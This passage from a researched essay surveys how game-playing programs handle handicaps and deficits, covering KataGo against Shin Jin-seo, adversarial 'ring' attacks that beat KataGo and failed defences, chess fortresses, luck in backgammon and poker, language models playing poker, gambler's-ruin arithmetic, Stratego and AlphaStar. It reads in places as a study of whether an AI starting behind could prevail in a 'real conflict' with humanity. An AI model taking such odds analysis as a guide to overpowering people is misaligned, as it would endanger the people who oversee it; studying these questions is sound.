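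The 2026 match is better evidence because Shin is the top-ranked player in the world and was playing for a large prize. The time limits strongly favoured him. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse also believes that the organisers had partly turned down KataGo's handicap settings, which make it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent.

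Shin lost the first game. KataGo's third move was so strange that he expected tricks and defended too much. He tried to make up for it by attacking in the centre, but lost the fight. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled a whole corner and left KataGo less room to catch up, much as titotal traded pieces against Stockfish. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin briefly thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. He won a quieter third game by 11.5 points.

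He had therefore lost only about 7 points of his starting lead in the third game. Taken literally, this would mean that he could play almost evenly with no extra stone, just the first move and no komi. Morse pointed this out but did not believe it. A player with a large lead can avoid complicated fights that he would have to risk in a level game, so the final margin is a poor guide to how he would do without the handicap.

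Compared with Fine Art's record, the result suggests that the conditions mattered. Morse says Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute a move. If KataGo had the same chance in each game, Shin would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least two out of three. His skill, his five hours and the weakened settings probably all helped, but three games are too few to tell how much each contributed.

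Before strong programs existed, Go players said that a top professional would need about three stones against God. The recent results fit that guess fairly well but don't test it, because KataGo isn't perfect, and a perfect player that expected perfect replies might, like Stockfish, be bad at coming from behind. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the final game at 99%, evidently a computer's estimate for two equally strong players. But Fine Art won most of its games from about the same starting position.

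### How KataGo learns to play from behind

KataGo's developer, David Wu, described its training for unequal games in the discussion of titotal's post. KataGo learns by playing itself. In some of these games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides have this information. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes. The side with less search learns to prefer simpler positions, where a shallow search does less harm. Some games also start with handicap stones or an adjusted komi.

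The same neural network plays both sides. Wu explained that if the stronger side found a trick that worked too well, the weaker side would learn to avoid it. The training therefore favours general strategies over tricks that might fail against other opponents. Morse says that when a user sets up a handicap game, KataGo plays as if it had enough extra search to make the game fair. Wu regarded this part of the training as relatively minor.

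The Leela odds bots also learn to play for mistakes, but they train against opponents that imitate humans. KataGo trains against a copy of itself that has less time, which makes different mistakes from a person. Morse thinks this helped Shin in the second game. Shin chose an extremely complicated opening sequence that a player working it out for the first time would almost certainly get wrong, but he had memorised the correct moves, many of which professionals had learned from KataGo. Practice against a copy with less search would not prepare a program for an opponent who had studied its moves in advance.

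### A program trained to beat KataGo

More seriously, a program that plays against copies of itself may never expose a weakness that all the copies share. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses by training a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary's network started from random settings and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, but did not use its weights. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely replies. This gave the adversary a nearly exact model of its opponent, whereas a Leela odds bot has only a rough model of the human it plays. The adversary first played against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search. As it began to win, the researchers moved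 it on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search, up to about 131,000 nodes a move.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It led KataGo to pass when KataGo evaluated itself as far ahead, and then passed as well, which ended the game. The adversary was then ahead on points under the strict rules that computers use. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game.

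With that rule in place, they trained another adversary, which found a much deeper problem. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually has time to save its stones, but it doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

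This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 nodes a move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already better than any human at a few hundred nodes. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million nodes a move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had one last chance to win and let it search a billion nodes in each, but it chose a losing move every time.

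The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the player who usually wins a matchup must have the higher rating, and that would put amateurs above professionals.

### Giving the program nine stones

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 nodes a move.

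Pelrine then gave the KGS bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with a nine-stone handicap would win virtually every game against any human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot began more than 100 points ahead but lost because it let Pelrine capture enough of the board to overcome that lead.

Giving the bot nine stones made Pelrine's job somewhat harder, because those stones surrounded the inner group from the start. The attack also left gaps that the bot could have used to save itself but did not. By contrast, Shin, a far stronger player, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo with ordinary play.

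Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. People did better than the adversary because they could adapt the trick to a new opponent. They used it to beat several other top programs, including Fine Art, which had given Ke Jie a two-stone handicap.

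### Trying to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added to its training a small share of games, at first 0.08%, that started from positions where the attack was already under way. KataGo could soon beat the original adversary. But after further training by Wang and colleagues against the improved network, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different version of the attack.

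In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Wu had suggested that the usual networks might judge a group's safety by a local method that failed on large rings.

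| Program attacked | Type of attack | Nodes per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
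| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. The rows are an imperfect record of progress because the researchers trained some adversaries for longer than others. But every defended program remained vulnerable to an adversary trained specifically against it, usually with a fraction of the computation used for the program itself.

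The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary did well when KataGo searched only 512 nodes a move but won 4% of games when it searched 4,096. KataGo also reliably beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But what it learned about one kind of ring did not carry over well to the next. Tseng and colleagues note that people hardly notice the differences between these rings and can easily teach a beginner to defend against all of them.

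The "gift" attack was the only really different trick. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Wu confirmed in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* on the forum LessWrong that the attacks on the vision transformer and on the nine-round program still targeted rings.

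The result for the vision transformer suggests that the usual network design was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play training, since playing only against an opponent that reasons the same way gives a program little incentive to explore. KataGo's unequal games, in which one side searches more, would not help, because that side can exploit only the mistakes it detects, and neither side detected the danger to a ring of stones.

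Combining the two types of network has worked better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this design to reduce an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, KataGo's earlier defences had also looked good against adversaries it had already faced. A harder test would be to train a new adversary against the combined network.

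### What it took to find the blind spot

Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo to analyse their games in the three years after its release in 2019, and they could have found the weakness by accident. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited it before their adversary did. The adversary needed about a million training games and 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, although an earlier version already won 94% of its games after about half that much computing. It also needed an opponent that did not change while it practised.

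Using the trick was far easier than finding it. Pelrine learned it from game records, and it worked on commercial programs whose networks outsiders could not examine. A defender who knows about a particular attack can also stop it with relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. A program that kept learning during the attack might therefore be much harder to beat than the frozen copies in these experiments.

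People sometimes find a program's weak spot without such preparation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the fourth game of Lee Sedol's 2016 match against AlphaGo, when Lee played a move that AlphaGo had not predicted. AlphaGo then made a mistake and lost. But Lee managed this only once and lost the match 4–1, whereas a player who knows the ring attack can repeat it in game after game.

### Fortresses in chess

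Chess engines have a milder blind spot for "fortresses", positions in which the side with less material has blocked every way in. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks that cannot break through, while Black moves the king back and forth. A beginner can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as a clear win for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does no better on these positions.

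Stockfish's developers could probably fix this, but they have had little reason to. According to a commenter on the post, every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games between versions of the program. Fortresses are so rare in those games that recognising them has not added enough strength to justify more complicated code. Stockfish, like KataGo, improves mainly by playing against itself, so it can keep a weakness that its copies seldom exploit.

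The post argues that an AI could defeat humanity while still failing at some things people find easy, much as Stockfish beats every human despite misjudging fortresses. That is a fair conclusion from the chess example, since fortresses are hard to reach and usually give the weaker side only a draw. KataGo's weakness was far more serious because an opponent could create the ring deliberately, in almost any game, and win.

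## Poker and backgammon: small advantages when luck decides each round

In chess and Go, a much stronger player who starts on level terms almost never loses. Dice and cards change this, because even a perfect player can roll badly or hold the worse hand. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) treats such a game as a mixture. A coin toss decides a share α of the games, and skill decides the rest, so the better player's chance of winning is

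P = α/2 + (1 − α) × E

where E is the chance of winning a game of pure skill, which follows the same kind of curve as the Elo formula. An infinitely good player has an E of 1 but still wins only 1 − α/2 of the time. If luck decides half the games, nobody can win more than 75%.

A small advantage in each round adds up over many rounds. A player who wins 55% of rounds will win a best-of-11 series 63% of the time, a best-of-101 series about 84% and a best-of-1,001 series 99.9%. This happens because the lead from skill grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number.

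### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players each race 15 pieces around a board, moving by the roll of two dice. According to *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (freerangestats.info, 2016), a master beats a beginner in about 75% of one-point matches (single games) and in nearly all matches to 11 points or more. If a beginner is about as weak as an opponent can be, luck decides roughly half of all single games.

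Luck matters even more between players of similar skill. The same author used a program to analyse about 650 of their own online matches, estimating how much each roll and each decision had changed the players' chances. The player with the better dice won 97.9% of the matches, while the player who made the smaller errors won 65%.

The program GNU Backgammon has a rating of about 2100 on the online server FIBS, according to its manual, GNU Backgammon (2013). New players start at 1500. FIBS predicts results with a version of the Elo formula that allows for the length of the match:

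P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

where D is the rating difference and N is the number of points needed to win. For a program rated 2100, the formula gives these chances:

| Match length | Against a player rated 1900 | Against a player rated 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% | 59% |
| 5 points | 63% | 68% |
| 11 points | 68% | 76% |
| 25 points | 76% | 85% |

Chow (2023) recalls a regular in an online forum who reported winning 40% of five-point matches against GNU Backgammon, a record that fits these predictions quite well.

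The best human players do better. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) describes the usual measure of their play, an error rate equal to 500 times the average amount a player gives up per decision, in units of the stake. A rate of 4 or lower earns the title of grandmaster, and a rate below about 2 is considered superhuman. Chow describes a study of about 19,000 online matches in which each point of difference in error rate added 2.23 percentage points to the better player's chance of winning. At that rate, a program with no measurable errors would win about 59% of its matches against a grandmaster with an error rate of 4.

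That study found, oddly, that it made no difference whether a match was to 5 points or 17. Chow suspected that there were too few matches, or that errors matter little until a match is nearly over. But OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, which draws on 3.3 million matches, finds that a player whose error rate is 10 points lower wins between 59.7% and 73.4% of the time, depending on the length of the match. These data include one-point matches, which the earlier study left out, so length may matter mostly in very short matches. Scaling the 59.7% down to the smaller gap in error rate between a perfect program and the grandmaster suggests that the program would win only about 54% of single games.

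With advantages this small, the worse player can easily win a short contest. In 1979 the program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1, although a former champion had given it only a 35–40% chance. The program's author admits in *Backgammon AI* that it had the better dice. In 1998 TD-Gammon, a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, lost a 100-game series to Malcolm Davis by eight points. According to *TD Gammon*, later analysis found that its mistakes had lost it 0.050 points a game and Davis's had lost him 0.183, so it should have finished about 13 points ahead. Luck would typically have moved the result by about 10 points if every game had been worth one point, and by more in practice because many games are worth more.

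Developers therefore need huge samples to compare programs. Strehl cites a test in which one engine beat another by 0.07 points a game over 10 million games.

Before rolling, a backgammon player may also offer to double the value of the game, and the opponent must accept or concede at the current value. Doubling tends to shorten a match, which leaves the better player fewer games in which to benefit from skill. Pack (2014) analysed a world championship final, played to 25 points, in which the technically weaker player won with a consistent doubling strategy, though good rolls helped. The stronger player, Lars Trabolt, tried to keep the games calm, but Pack thinks he overdid it.

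### How a poker program becomes hard to exploit

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the players have two private cards each, share five cards on the table and can bet any amount they have over four rounds of betting. A player who bets only with the best hands will find that everyone folds, so a good strategy has to include some bluffs, as it does in games with hidden pieces. Most strong programs of the past decade worked out how often to bluff with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe it roughly as follows:

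1. The program plays a hand against copies of itself, choosing at random to begin with.
2. At each of its decisions, it works out how much better or worse every other action would have done. It can do this because it has the strategies of all the copies.
3. It adds each difference to a running total for that action, called the regret.
4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

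In this example, a program with a middling hand can fold, call or raise. It chooses only among actions with positive total regret, each with a probability proportional to that total. The figures below are made up and leave out a weighting for how likely the other players were to reach that point.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the first round | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Total regret | 0 | −2 | +2 |
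| Value in the second round | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Total regret | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Probability in the third round | 40% | 20% | 40% |

In the first round the program picks each action a third of the time and averages −1, less than it would have earned by raising. It then raises every time, but the copy it is playing has also changed its strategy, and raising now loses 3. After two rounds it mixes all three actions. If there are only two players, the average of all the program's strategies approaches an equilibrium over many rounds.

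In two-player poker, equilibrium play cannot lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players take turns in the better seat. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, poker is complicated enough that people make outright mistakes. A program can therefore profit from equilibrium play without the model of human errors that the Leela odds bots need. But the guarantee applies only when neither side starts with an advantage.

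### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading specialists in the two-player game. Its developers' paper, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), called this the first time an AI had defeated top humans in no-limit poker. An earlier program, DeepStack, had beaten professionals too, but *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes those professionals as "non-elite".

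*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that Libratus used regret minimisation before the match to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version of poker. From the third betting round onwards, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand and recalculated whenever the opponent bet. It also extended the blueprint to cover bets its opponents had made, which made it harder for them to keep exploiting gaps in it.

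In 2019, Pluribus became the first program to beat professionals at six-player poker. With more than two players, regret minimisation is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and playing one would not guarantee that a player avoids losing, so only a match could show whether the method worked. Brown and Sandholm report two experiments, with win rates measured in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.

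| Format | Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13, five at a time | 10,000 over 12 days | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson | 5,000 each | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.014 |

The copies could not team up against the human, because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were. Everyone in the first group had won more than $1 million at poker, and they split $50,000 based on their results. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, calculated that it would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip had been worth a dollar. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Libratus and DeepStack had won at higher rates in the two-player game.

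These win rates were calculated with AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of the luck in the cards and in the program's own random choices. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision. Without it, the standard error in the first experiment would have been about 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, too large to distinguish a win rate of 4.8 from luck.

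The evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning, and a two-sided test, which also allows for its losing, would have put the first result just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. Ferguson's losses could also have been bad luck (p = 0.107). The case rests mainly on Pluribus having won in both experiments.

Luck can hide a poker player's skill for thousands of hands. Pluribus gained about a twentieth of a big blind per hand, while the cards typically moved the result of a hand by seven or eight big blinds. If its true win rate was 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, it would have had a 58% chance of being ahead after 1,000 hands, 74% after 10,000 and 98% after 100,000.

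### Poker programs in 2026

Strong poker play has come to require much less computing. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) says that Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours, while Pluribus computed its blueprint in 12,400, for about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Poker players now study with programs of this kind. One such program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues say that strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

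They have since made the program available as a test opponent, and researchers have used it to measure how well general-purpose language models play the two-player game.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill's rules | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −13.2 |
| PokerSkill's rules alone | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
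| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4 would have lost less at poker by folding every hand. The models improved very quickly, but GPT-5.5 was still losing when Li and colleagues tested it in May 2026. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 even misread its own cards about 2% of the time, usually by confusing hands of one suit with hands of two.

PokerSkill is a set of rules written by expert players. It classifies the situation, gives a language model the relevant advice and limits it to a few reasonable actions. The rules alone did no better than GPT-5.5 alone, but combining them cut losses by more than half.

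The results may overstate how well the models play, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, for instance, it re-raised only with its very best hands. An opponent who noticed this could fold to those re-raises and save a lot of money.

### Starting with a tenth of the money

These games measure how much skill is worth per round, but not how far it can make up for a poor start. A classic problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, includes both skill and a poor start. Two players have N units of money between them, and the poorer one has i. They bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. The poorer player wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p.

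Let P(i) be the poorer player's chance of ending up with everything. After one bet the player has either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra unit raises the chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. Since P(0) is 0 and P(N) is 1, adding up these steps gives

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

If p is exactly one half, the formula reduces to i/N, so a player with 10 of the 100 units has a 10% chance of taking everything. With the same stake, a player who wins 55% of the bets has a q/p of about 0.818. The tenth power of this is 0.134 and the hundredth is almost zero, so the player's chance rises to about 87%. Winning 51% of the bets gives about a 34% chance, and winning 51.7% gives about an even chance against an opponent who starts with nine times as much money.

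Bet size matters as much as skill. A player who starts with 10 of the 100 units in play and bets 10 at a time has the same chance of winning them all as a player who starts with 1 unit of 10 and bets 1 at a time, if both are equally likely to win each bet.

| Size of each bet | No skill advantage | Wins 51% of bets | Wins 55% of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit | 10% | 55% | 98% |
| 1 unit | 10% | 34% | 87% |
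| 2 units | 10% | 21% | 63% |
| 5 units | 10% | 14% | 34% |
| 10 units | 10% | 12% | 21% |

With 10-unit bets, the poorer player is ruined by losing the first one, and would have to win about 67% of bets to have an even chance overall. A poorer but more skilled player is therefore better off with many small bets. A richer but weaker player is better off with a few large ones, much as the weaker backgammon finalist was right to double.

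Once the bets are small, the richer side's wealth hardly affects who wins. If the richer side had 990 units instead of 90, the 55% player would still win about 87% of the time. Nearly all the risk of going broke comes early, while the poorer player has few units. The extra money does make the contest longer, at about 8,600 bets on average instead of about 770.

The formula ignores what the richer side could do in that time. If it learned from its losses and was playing equally well after 100 bets, the 55% player would have an average of just under 20 units at that point, and the chance of taking everything would fall from 87% to about 20%. The richer side could also raise the stakes or stop playing. If it stopped as soon as the poorer player had doubled the original 10 units, it would keep 80.

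The formula also assumes that a player's chance of winning the next bet doesn't depend on how much money they have left. But in chess, a side with fewer pieces has fewer ways to win any back. A real conflict might be like chess in this way, and it might not consist of many small rounds.

The famous poker matches did not test whether skill can make up for a smaller stack, because each player's chips were reset to the full amount before every hand. GTO Wizard's benchmark does the same, with 20,000 chips a side. Resetting makes the results easier to measure, but a program can lose everything in one hand and start the next with as many chips as its opponent. A proper test would start the program with a tenth of the chips and carry its losses over from hand to hand, so that it could go broke.

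## Stratego, StarCraft II and Diplomacy: hidden forces, speed and allies

In the board game Stratego, the opponent's whole army is hidden and can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a poker opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands. In the video game StarCraft II, most of the map is hidden, and players build up their forces and fight in real time. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate with one another, so a player with few pieces can compensate by finding allies. Programs have played strong humans at all three games. In the main matches everyone started with equal or nearly equal forces, so the results measure how much skill is worth under these conditions, and only indirectly how large a deficit it could overcome.

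### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces at one end of a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the higher rank usually wins. The ranks run from the Spy (1) to the Marshal (10), but a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it. Each side also has six bombs, which cannot move, and a Flag. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game.

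DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego in 2022 by playing itself, using a method designed to approach equilibrium play. It chose its moves without searching ahead. DeepMind (2022) describes a game in which DeepNash lost a Major (7) and a Colonel (8) early but located its opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors in the process. The human still had every piece ranked 7 or above, but DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won. In another game, it chased a Colonel with a Scout (2), one of the weakest pieces. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and tried to ambush it with the Spy, but the Scout captured the Spy.

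The first of these games is the closest the Stratego results come to an odds game, but DeepNash gained information in exchange for the two pieces. A program that started without them would have the same deficit without that information.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, which made it look stronger than it was. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the best players had already left the site. Those who remained did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

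Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, which works as follows:

1. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Both learn by playing against copies of themselves.
2. Early in training, the program changes its strategy in large steps, and a penalty keeps its play close to random. Both the steps and the penalty shrink as it improves. If the play loses its randomness too soon, the program stops improving and often becomes easy to exploit.
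3. Before each move, a third network guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. With 20 legal moves to choose from, the program draws about 50 possible arrangements and tries every move in each of them, which makes 1,000 trials.
4. In each trial it plays on until the two sides have made 40 moves between them, choosing the moves for both, and then evaluates the position.
5. It raises the probability of the moves that did well on average, and picks one at random according to the new probabilities.

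Training took about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash needed 5.5 billion games, and its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The last column below shows each score as a rating lead, calculated with the Elo formula.

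| Program | Opponents | Wins, losses, draws | Score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash, 2022 | Players on Gravon | 42 wins in 50 games | 84% | about 290 |
| DeepNash, 2023 | World Championship attendees | 19, 9, 0 | 68% | about 130 |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | Pim Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | 85% | about 300 |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | World Championship attendees | 38, 2, 0 | 95% | about 510 |
| Ataraxos, at Barrage | Pim Niemeijer | 31, 14, 5 | 67% | about 120 |

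(Barrage is a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.)

If Niemeijer and Ataraxos had been equally likely to win each decisive game, the program's chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 would have been about 1 in 3,900. Niemeijer had several advantages. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. The games were spread over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and he earned $100 for each win. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the program's inability to adapt a large handicap. Nobody has measured how large, but KataGo's losses to the ring attack suggest that a frozen program can be very vulnerable once an opponent finds a weakness. Twenty games were evidently too few for Niemeijer to find one.

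Players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos moves its pieces so that they are hard to identify. It uses some bluffs less often than humans do, but also tries bluffs that humans consider far too risky. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent so persistently that some people find it rude, and the players thought it was better than humans at turning bad positions into draws or wins. These are impressions, not backed by a count of how often it recovered from a given loss of material. They suggest that it would be harder to beat at odds than Stockfish, although its developers did not train it to play from behind.

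The developers' tests also show roughly how much it helps to work out what the opponent is hiding. Searching before each move raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218. The rating was 2148 when the search assumed that the opponent's past moves had been random and so revealed little about the pieces. More than half of the gain therefore seems to come from interpreting the opponent's moves, though the margins of error overlap. A third version had no limit on how far its search could depart from the strategy it had learned in training. Its rating was 1733, much lower than with no search, because it had tailored its moves to the quirks of its own simulated opponent. The Leela odds bots run a similar risk when they rely on the opponent making a particular mistake.

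### StarCraft II

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings and soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game. The game runs in real time, and players can see enemy units only when some of their own are nearby.

A small start differs from a missing chess piece because the forces grow, so the weaker side can catch up by growing faster. Suppose one side begins with half as many resources as the other but manages them better, so that its economy doubles 1.2 times in the time the other's doubles once. It catches up after the larger economy has doubled five times. If it starts with a tenth of the resources, the larger economy doubles nearly 17 times before it catches up. Real games don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since growth slows as nearby resources run out, but the weaker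 side's main problem is still to survive until its better management closes the gap. The richer side can attack before then.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game in two stages. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then spent 44 days playing in a league of programs. Some of these, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs, much as the Go adversary did with KataGo. In a smaller experiment, adding the exploiters raised the main programs' rating from 1540 to 1824.

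AlphaStar's first public results came from matches in December 2018, in which it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind (2019) stressed that the games took place under professional match conditions. Scientific American reports that critics replied that the program's speed and precision were superhuman. Many viewers pointed to a game in which AlphaStar controlled several groups of soldiers at once, in a way no human could, and won a battle that MaNa arguably should have won. The program could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human sees one screenful at a time. In January 2019 MaNa beat a newer version that had to move a camera as people do.

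AlphaStar averaged fewer actions a minute than professionals, who make more than 300, but this does not settle the argument. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that a fair comparison also has to allow for the accuracy of each click, the camera, and the difference between actions in a battle and routine ones. Many of a professional's clicks do nothing useful, so a program that wastes none can achieve more with fewer clicks.

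According to Vinyals and colleagues, some earlier programs could make tens of thousands of actions a minute or view the whole map, yet still lost to strong amateurs. So AlphaStar's strategy must have contributed a good deal to its wins, even if its precision decided some battles.

For the next version, DeepMind consulted professionals about fair limits. AlphaStar could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to use the game's camera. It reacted to what it observed after a delay of about 110 milliseconds, but it could take longer to respond to something new because it chose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. Under these limits, it averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents, but its peak rate was far lower. Playing as the Terrans, one of the game's three races, it averaged 183 to their 174 and peaked at 571 to their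 873.

This version played anonymously on the official European servers and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races. It won 61 of its last 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of players. These results are not evidence that AlphaStar could beat the world's best players without its earlier advantages. It also never faced an opponent who knew what it was and could play it repeatedly, as Niemeijer could with Ataraxos.

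Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar with different limits on how fast they could act, which amounts to a handicap experiment on speed. These versions all played the same race on the same map.

| Actions allowed, compared with the normal limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1145 |
| 25% | 1419 |
| 50% | 1536 |
| 100% | 1540 |
| 200% | 1411 |
| No limit | 1392 |

Halving the limit on AlphaStar's actions barely lowered its Elo rating. At a tenth of the normal limit, or roughly two actions every five seconds, its rating fell by about 400 points, but it was still about 540 points above the "elite" opponent that comes with the game. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 96% under the Elo formula. A good player can evidently beat a bad one despite a very large disadvantage in speed.

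The other half of the table is harder to interpret, because extra speed should not make a program weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent their training on the fine control of units and learned fewer strategies. If so, we cannot tell from the experiment how much AlphaStar gained from its speed in 2018. The ratings also come from games between programs, and slowness may matter more or less against programs than against people.

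A newer program has beaten the best humans at Generals.io, a simpler real-time game in which players expand their armies across a mostly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program beat the two strongest players 189–67 and 32–18 after seven days of training on four graphics cards. These scores imply leads of about 180 and 100 rating points, so the program still lost at least a quarter of its games against each player.

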